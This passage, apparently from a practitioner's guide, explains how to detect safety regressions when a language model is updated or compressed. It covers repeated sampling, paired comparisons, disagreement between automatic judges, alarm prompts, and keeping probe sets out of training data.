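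Many hosted services don't provide token probabilities, and a finer grading scale is a poor replacement. Kaplan had a second AI judge rate replies from 1 to 7, but with reasoning on, 97% of the replies from the model trained on correct advice got the top mark, so the ratings hit a ceiling just as the pass rate did. Customers without access to probabilities have to rely on borderline prompts and repeated answers.

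### 6. Compare the same prompts before and after, with repeats

Both versions should answer the same prompts under the same settings, as in Kaplan's paired comparisons, and each should answer every prompt more than once. Xu and Wu asked three GPT versions 900 questions 50 times each and found 202 cases in which a question's pass rate had reliably fallen from one version to another. When they drew a single answer per version at random, 105 of those cases showed no change and 10 appeared to improve. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, one answer per version at temperature 0 missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

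Repeated runs also reveal losses that are offset in the average by gains on other prompts. All nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but scores on 8% of the prompts got reliably worse. In a safety test, an improvement on drug questions should not offset a loss on fraud questions.

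Some answers will change after almost any alteration to a model. Kaya made 8-bit copies of his three models, and the copies assigned nearly the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals. Between 3% and 10% of the prompts still got a different safety label, although the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which was within the noise. An engineer who treated every changed label as a regression would therefore raise an alarm after every harmless update. She should first measure how many labels a harmless change alters in her own test, and count an update as a regression only if it alters more.

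Automatic judges also introduce errors. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal classifier and a safety classifier disagreed on about 9,650 of 91,090 replies. In most of these disagreements, the reply contained no explicit refusal but the safety classifier rated it safe. A tester who counts refusals and one who counts harmful replies could therefore report different results for the same model.

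Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes matter less in a before-and-after comparison, because the same bias affects both versions and cancels. Kaya's results suggest that it may cancel only partly. His judge marked 21% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B and its compressed copy as harmful, while he marked 38% when labeling them blind. Both sets of labels showed more harm after compression, but the increase was 6 points in the judge's labels and 19 in Kaya's, with a wide margin of error. The two sets differed most on replies that the 128-token limit had cut short. The engineer can avoid some of these differences by letting replies finish, and she should read a sample from both versions without knowing which is which.

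### 7. Keep a few canonical prompts as an alarm

The original ten questions can still expose a collapse within minutes, before anyone runs a longer test. They can also catch faults that switch safety off for a fraction of requests, if she asks them many times through the service her customers use.

A single failure is worth investigating, because a healthy model with a margin of 6 will fail one of the ten questions only about once in 40 checks. If the engineer asks the failed question another 20 times, a healthy model has about a 5% chance of failing it again. She should report the results for these ten questions separately from the borderline score, because ten near-certain passes would dilute a change in that score.

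### 8. Keep the set out of training and renew it

If the probes end up in the training data, the model may learn the right answers to those prompts without becoming safer on similar ones. The scores would then stay high while other refusals weakened. This can easily happen by accident, such as when a colleague collects the model's worst replies to the probes and adds corrected versions to the next round of fine-tuning. The engineer should store the set separately, search new training data for close matches, and write new examples to repair any weakness the probes expose.

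A probe set becomes less informative as the model changes, even if the set stays secret. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that the most informative questions in one benchmark shifted during a training run, from very easy ones at the start to very difficult ones at the end. For the same reason, *DualEval* (2026) recommends recalibrating small test sets as models' abilities change. After a safety improvement, the model may pass many of the engineer's borderline prompts almost every time, and after an accepted loss, it may fail some of them almost every time.

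She should repeat the screening whenever she adopts a new version as her baseline, and replace the prompts that have drifted towards either end. Running both the old and new sets once on that version would let her connect the two series of scores. She should also compare new versions with the original model from time to time, because five successive updates could each reduce the margin by 0.1 and pass her test, yet together produce the 0.5 loss she set out to detect.
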